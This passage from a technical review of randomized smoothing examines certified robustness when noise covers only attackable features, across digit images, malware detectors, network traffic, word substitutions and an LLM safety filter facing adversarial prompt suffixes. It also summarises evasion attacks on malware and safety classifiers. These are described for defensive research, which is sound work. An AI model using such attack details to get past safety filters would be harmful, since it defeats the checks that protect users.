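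Certified budgets show a similar gap. With noise on both text and image, the average budget was 3.07 tokens for attacks confined to an appended suffix and 0.33 for changes anywhere in the text. With text noise only, the averages were 3.26 and 1.02. The difference between suffix and whole-text budgets doesn't isolate the effect of confining the noise, because the attackers differ too. Someone who can edit the whole text can change the words that make a prompt unsafe, and Delattre and colleagues report that changing one or two tokens is often enough to reverse the verdict. Each average also leaves out examples for which no method certified anything, so the suffix and whole-text averages probably cover different prompts.

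A direct test would keep the suffix attacker and change only where the noise is placed. If the whole-text noise also covers the padding, its certificates already apply to appended tokens, and the low average would mostly reflect how much the noise damages the vote on clean text.

### Dropping the attackable features

A defender who knows which features an attacker can change could remove them and train a classifier on the rest. As with a patch in a known position, one run of that classifier is then enough to certify a prediction at every budget. For the windowed digits, the classifier would use only the 239 pixels outside the window.

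If the attacker may change all the attackable features, smoothing with noise confined to those features can never achieve higher certified accuracy than the best classifier that ignores them. Suppose smoothing certifies an image as a 4 against every possible change to the window. Every image with the same 239 pixels outside the window then also receives the label 4. We can therefore build a classifier that uses only those 239 pixels and gives the same label whenever such a certificate exists. Its accuracy is at least the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy against changes to the whole window.

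Confined noise can do better than ignoring the window only at smaller budgets, where the smoothed classifier can still use some of the information in the window. If the pixels outside the window fit both a 4 and a 9, a classifier that ignores the window cannot tell them apart. A smoothed classifier can use the window to recognise the 4 and may still certify it against two flips. How often this happens depends on how much information the attackable features add to the others.

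Wollschläger and colleagues don't report how well a classifier does without the 17 pixels, and Li doesn't test models without the directly controllable features. On HIKARI-2021, such a model would still have 57 features. Without its score, we can't tell whether the 25 directly controllable features contributed anything to the 82% and 100% certified there with confined noise.

Dropping the attackable features would be easy for the safety filter. To add noise only to the suffix, the defender has to know where it starts, and so could cut it off instead. In the experiment, this would restore the clean prompt exactly, whatever the attacker appended. In practice, it would also remove the endings of longer legitimate prompts, and the filter would miss any harmful request in the part it cut.

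Research on malware comes closer to testing this approach. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) studies classifiers that detect malicious PDF files. It defines a feature as conserved if changing that feature alone would break the malicious function. One example is the structure that makes a document run a script when opened.

Standard statistical methods of feature selection did not find these features or produce robust classifiers. Such methods tend to select features that separate malicious from harmless files in ordinary data, including some that are easy to fake. For instance, malicious PDFs often have no author listed, but an attacker can easily add one.

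Hidost, one of the detectors in that study, was redesigned to use far fewer features than its predecessor, partly to resist attacks that imitate harmless files. The researchers tested both with an attack that repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a malicious PDF. The older detector withstood the attack on 16% of the test files, and Hidost on only 2%. Dropping features guarantees robustness only if the attacker can't change any of the features that remain.

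Some defences keep a feature but limit how it can affect the answer. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes work by Incer and colleagues on classifiers whose maliciousness score never falls when a feature's value rises. An attacker then can't hide malware by adding harmless content and has to remove something, which might break the attack. According to the paper, deletions are often easy, so this protects only against additions.

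### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would use the same attacker to compare adding noise only to the attackable features, adding it to all features, and dropping the attackable features. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) points out that an earlier study, which concluded that feature selection makes classifiers easier to evade, compared models with different numbers of features at the same total distortion. Five changes affect half of a ten-feature input but only a twentieth of a hundred-feature one. Testing every defence against the same set of possible attacks on the original input, and counting changes even to features that a defence ignores, avoids this problem.

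The defences should also use the same test inputs, type of base classifier and training compute, with each model trained for the noise it will face. Using one noise level throughout would show how much leaving the fixed features clean raises the vote. To find the best defence, the tester should choose the noise level and the number of training copies separately for each method, on data kept apart from the test. A model can often tolerate stronger noise when the noise is confined, and a shared level would hide that advantage.

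The results should give certified accuracy at each budget. A model that drops the attackable features would have the same certified accuracy at every budget, so confined noise would be worth its extra runs only at the budgets where its certified accuracy is higher. Training each method several times would show whether a gap as large as Li's 19 points is due to more than chance variation in fine-tuning.

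## Whether the attackable features can be known in advance

Confined noise protects only the features on the defender's list, and the vote doesn't show when that list is wrong. For example, a base classifier might output "4" exactly when pixel 18, which lies outside the noised window, is white. If pixel 18 is white in the clean image, every noisy copy gets the label 4, so p_A is 1 and the image is certified against any attack on the window. But flipping pixel 18 lowers the share of votes for 4 from 1 to 0. Stronger noise in the window wouldn't help, because it would still leave pixel 18 unchanged.

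The opposite mistake, listing pixels that the attacker can't reach, only reduces accuracy. The certificate then also covers attacks that will never happen, which makes it conservative but still valid. A certificate is valid as long as it covers every input the attacker can produce.

### A little noise everywhere

A defender who doubts the list can add weak noise to the other features too. If the noise flips a feature with probability θ, below one half, the earlier formula for one changed feature becomes

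p_A > 1 − θ/(2(1 − θ)).

In the running example there are 239 pixels outside the window.

| Flip probability outside the window | Background pixels flipped per copy | p_A needed to cover one flip there | Unanimous copies needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 72 | 0.786 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 0.944 | 121 |
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.995 | 1,365 |
| 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.9995 | about 13,800 |
| 0 | 0 | impossible | impossible |

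Flipping one background pixel in a hundred is thus enough to certify against a stray flip, though only when the vote is almost unanimous.

The exact linear program becomes slow when the noise has many different levels. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, use a looser condition that stays simple. Each change to the input uses up part of a fixed allowance η, and a change to feature d costs w_d:

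Σ w_d |x′_d − x_d|^p < η.

For Gaussian noise, p is 2, w_d is 1/σ_d² and η is (Φ⁻¹(p_A))². For bit flips, each changed bit simply costs w_d, with

w_d = ln((1 − θ_d)²/θ_d + θ_d²/(1 − θ_d)) and η = ln(1 + (μ − ½)²/ζ).

In the discrete version, the smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's scores for each label instead of counting votes. The mean score for A over the noisy copies is μ, and ζ is its variance. The proof limits how far the mean can fall by using the average likelihood ratio around the attacked input. Because the noise flips each bit independently, that average is a product over the changed bits, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of costs. (The theorem in the main text omits the square on μ − ½, which would make the allowance too large. The proof includes it.)

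With a mean score of 0.95 and a variance of 0.01, the allowance is 3.06. A flip uses 0.57 of it where θ is 0.3, 2.09 where θ is 0.1 and 4.59 where θ is 0.01. The certificate then covers five flips in the window, or one in the window and one in a background with θ = 0.1, but none in a background with θ = 0.01. As θ approaches zero, the amount a flip uses grows without limit, which is the same failure that a wrong list causes. The formula is also loose for plain votes. If every score is 0 or 1, a mean of 0.95 gives a variance of 0.0475 and an allowance of 1.66, which is enough for two flips, while the linear program certifies four.

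Schuchardt and colleagues designed localized smoothing for a different purpose, to certify models that return many labels at once, such as one for each pixel of a photograph. To predict the labels in one part of the photograph, they add little noise nearby, where the useful information is, and more noise far away. An attacker must choose a single altered photograph for all the labels, and the changes that do the most damage to one label may do little to another. A mixed-integer linear program uses the weights to calculate how many labels are guaranteed to stay the same under any allowed attack.

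On 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection, ordinary noise with σ = 0.1 gave a segmentation quality of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24. Localized noise between 0.09 and 0.2 gave a quality 6.1 points higher and a radius of 0.25. But localized smoothing divided each photograph into 15 cells and needed a separate set of copies for each. Ordinary smoothing did better over most of the range when it received the same total number of copies. On Citeseer, a citation network, localized smoothing did better even with a fifth as many copies per prediction. It certified more, especially against deleted words, and in some settings was over seven points more accurate.

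None of these tests used a wrong list of attackable features. The closest evidence is Li's finding that adding weak noise to the traffic features assumed to be fixed changed certified accuracy by at most two points. Localized noise still requires a guess about the input, but a bad guess makes some changes harder to certify instead of leaving them outside the certificate.

### Programs that must still run

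A malware author can alter a program only in ways that keep it working. Even with this restriction, *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender doesn't know where the attacker will change the file, only that the changes fall within one contiguous block of bytes. Its method adapts patch smoothing to files by cutting the first two megabytes into equal segments, classifying each one separately and taking a vote.

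With eight segments of 256 kilobytes, a block of up to 255 kilobytes can touch at most two segments. A lead of four votes for "malware" is therefore enough to certify that verdict, since ties count as malware. Accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 98.6% for the undefended detector, and certified accuracy was 40.9%. With 24 segments, accuracy fell to 90.2% and certified accuracy rose to 54.0%, but only blocks of up to about 85 kilobytes are then sure to touch at most two segments.

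This certificate is conservative inside the block because it allows for every possible change to the bytes, including those that would stop the program from running. It doesn't cover attackers who edit several places. Saha and colleagues tried such attacks on 200 malicious files for each detector. One attack, which moves instructions to other parts of the program, fooled the undefended detector 89.5% of the time and the smoothed versions between 1% and 42%. These rates are not guaranteed, and the researchers did not test an attacker who deliberately changes something in every segment, which they consider difficult but feasible.

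They also include inserted bytes in the threat model, but the certificate covers insertions only at the end of the file. Inserting one byte near the beginning shifts all later bytes by one place, which changes every later segment. This may help explain why an attack that extends a header near the start of the file succeeded up to 72% of the time against the smoothed detectors. Gibert and Le (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, report that earlier smoothing defences remained vulnerable to injected blocks. They cut files into chunks so that injected content fills a whole number of chunks and leaves the others intact, which lets them extend the certificate to insertions.

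Many detectors read a list of features extracted from the program instead of its bytes. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* why a limit on feature changes poorly describes real attackers. The attacker edits a program through a sequence of transformations, and four constraints determine which edits are possible: the transformations available, the program behaviour that must be preserved, whether the result looks plausible to a human analyst, and whether it withstands preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. Usually no procedure can turn a chosen list of features back into a working program. An edit made to produce one feature also produces others, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

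One paper presents an attack on Android malware detectors that transplants code into malicious apps. In experiments on a dataset of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. The paper also criticises earlier attacks for keeping the total feature change small, arguing that this limit matters less for real programs. A certificate for r changed features remains true, but one transplant may change far more than r features.

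In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) try to respect these dependencies. They extract 2,381 features from each Windows program and group them in blocks of about 50 related ones. To make each noisy copy, they keep 80% of the blocks, set the rest to zero and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the features they keep. Keeping or removing related features together makes the copies more realistic, but the noise is too weak to certify anything against a general attack. If the attacker gives one feature a new non-zero value, 72% of the copies of the attacked file contain that exact value, and no copy of the clean file does. The guaranteed vote after the attack is therefore at most 0.28, whatever formula converts votes into a radius.

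### Fields that change together

In tabular data, changing one field often forces changes in others. A loan applicant who alters a date of birth also alters the age that the lender calculates from it. Network traffic features have many such dependencies. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) treats them mainly as obstacles for attackers, who must satisfy every constraint at once and still deliver a working attack.

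Li argues that the certificate remains valid when features depend on each other, though it may be conservative. This is correct when all the linked features receive noise. For example, an attacker can't freely choose both the average and the spread of the delays between its packets, so the certified region includes combinations of the two that no real flow could have.

The argument fails when changing one feature forces a change in another that has no noise. A flow of 11 packets over 10 seconds has an average gap of one second. If the attacker sends one more packet in that time, the average gap falls to 0.91 seconds. On CIC-IDS-2018, Li adds noise to the count of the attacker's packets but not to the average gap, which the attacker controls only indirectly. The guaranteed vote then drops to zero, as it did for pixel 18. The theorem still holds for an attacker who changes only the listed features,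 but real attackers may be unable to do that.

The defender could get around this by adding noise to the attacker's moves instead of the features. One bit could record whether the attacker pads a certain packet, and another whether it delays one. The defender would flip these bits at random, rebuild the flow each time and recalculate all its features, so that the noisy copies would include the side effects too. The bit-string mapping allows this if the defender can recreate the same set of flows from whichever version arrives, which is easier for fixed, recognisable padding than for arbitrary delays.

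### Substitutes that depend on other words

In text, a word's permitted substitutes can depend on changes the attacker has already made. In "make a decision", an attacker could replace "make" with "take" or "decision" with "choice". After changing the phrase to "take a decision", the attacker can no longer use "choice", because "take a choice" is not idiomatic. The original and altered phrases therefore have different perturbation sets, but the bit-string proof requires both to have the same set.

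The defender can ignore the context and swap each pair independently. The noise then sometimes produces odd phrases such as "take a choice", which the base classifier must handle. The certificate is still valid, but it is slightly conservative because it also covers attacks that no careful writer would use.

Removing odd phrases from the noise is riskier. For example, the noise might swap each word with probability 0.3, while the defender redraws whenever the result is "take a choice".

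| Noisy copy | Probability around "make a decision" | Probability around "take a decision" |
|---|---|---|
| make a decision | 0.538 | 0.266 |
| make a choice | 0.231 | 0.114 |
| take a decision | 0.231 | 0.620 |

The standard threshold for one flip is 0.786, but the linear program gives 0.814 with the probabilities in the table. A defender using the standard threshold would certify a text with a clean vote of 0.80, although the vote after the attack could be as low as 0.46. The standard threshold is too low because the defender discards 9% of the draws around the original phrase and 21% of those around the altered one.

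### Discarding infeasible copies

The same mistake explains the earlier Gaussian example from Khilji and colleagues, in which the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.191 although the label changes only 0.1 away. The input is a single number and σ is 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if it is below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. For an input of −0.1, the system keeps 18.4% of all copies with label 0 and 13.6% with label 1. Label 0 therefore has 57.6% of the votes among the copies it keeps, which produces the false radius. By symmetry, the true boundary is at zero.

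The repair counts the discarded copies in the total. If s_A and s_B are the shares of all copies that survive with the leading label and with the runner-up, the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

In the example, this is (−0.9 + 1.1)/2 = 0.1, exactly the distance to the boundary. The classifier stays the same because dividing both shares by the same total doesn't change their order. In practice, the defender uses a lower confidence bound for s_A and an upper one for s_B. Neither bound requires extra runs of the model.

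A majority of the surviving votes, however large, cannot by itself certify any radius. If the filter in the example kept only copies more than 10 away from zero, an input about 0.11 from the boundary would get 90% of the surviving votes, and the ordinary formula would give a radius of 1.28.

Khilji and colleagues prove that the repair works for Gaussian noise. The linear program suggests a similar repair for discrete noise, since it can bound the probability of any fixed set of copies, including the set that survives with label A. In the "make a decision" example, a reported vote of 0.80 means that 72.8% of all draws survive with label A and 18.2% with the other label. One substitution could change these shares to 36.5% and 42.5%, so the corrected calculation rightly gives no certificate.

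The ordinary formula remains valid under a Gaussian filter if the surviving region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For example, requiring a flow's average packet size to lie between its minimum and maximum gives a convex region. This exception doesn't extend to bit flips. The rule that at most one of the two words may change is also linear, but it still raised the threshold from 0.786 to 0.814.

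Correcting an infeasible copy is safer than discarding it, because a fixed repair rule, such as recalculating a total from its parts, becomes part of the base classifier and the ordinary proof still holds. The rule must not depend on which input the copy came from. A filter that accepts only natural edits of the received text would treat the clean and attacked versions differently, so the repair formula does not cover it.

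Khilji and colleagues also tested a published image classifier that discards copies on which its confidence is 0.9 or lower. At a radius of 0.5, applying the ordinary formula to the surviving votes gave 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images as certified and correct. The repaired calculation gave 32.0%, which is lower than the 39.2% from smoothing without the filter. In a separate search over 128 images, they found 12 whose label changed inside the radius given by the ordinary formula.

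### Whether a certificate amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may give users false confidence. They mainly object that attacked inputs can have certificates too. A certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and if an attack has already succeeded, that different label may be the correct one. For example, a classifier that returns the same label with a score of 0.75 for every input would certify every input without detecting any attacks. In their view, a deployed system gets reliable information only when an input has no certificate.

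Defenders of certificates can reply that certified accuracy already penalises this classifier, because the metric counts only correct predictions. They can add that a certificate on the received input, like a direct check of that input, shows that no attack within the budget changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker within the certified limit cannot change the label, but note that the label may have been wrong from the start.

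This reply is weaker when changes can go only one way. If the attacker removes words from a review, a certificate for the received text must cover putting them back. Noise that removes words with probability 0.2 cannot provide such a certificate, even with a unanimous vote.

Another objection is that attackers may use a different measure of change from the one in the certificate. In Li's experiments, a Euclidean radius of 0.05 over 14 features covers a simultaneous shift of only 0.013 in each. Li acknowledges this gap and also reports results at the larger radius needed to cover a shift of 0.05 in every controllable feature. At that radius, certified accuracy was between 55% and 100% on two of the three datasets. Converting between measures in this way answers the objection when both apply to the same features, but not when the attacker changes a feature that the defender left out.

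Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by revealing where not to search, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This advice is sensible when the system doesn't need to publish its radii. Seeing a certificate doesn't make any attack inside the certified region possible, but it lets the attacker put more effort into searching outside it.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the reply that partial protection is better than none. They agree in principle, but expect the word "guarantee" to lead organisations to neglect other safeguards. Whether it does depends on how people understand the claim, and a robustness proof can't settle that. They cite research on how explanations of differential privacy mechanisms affect users' confidence in them, and call for similar attention to how developers present certificates.
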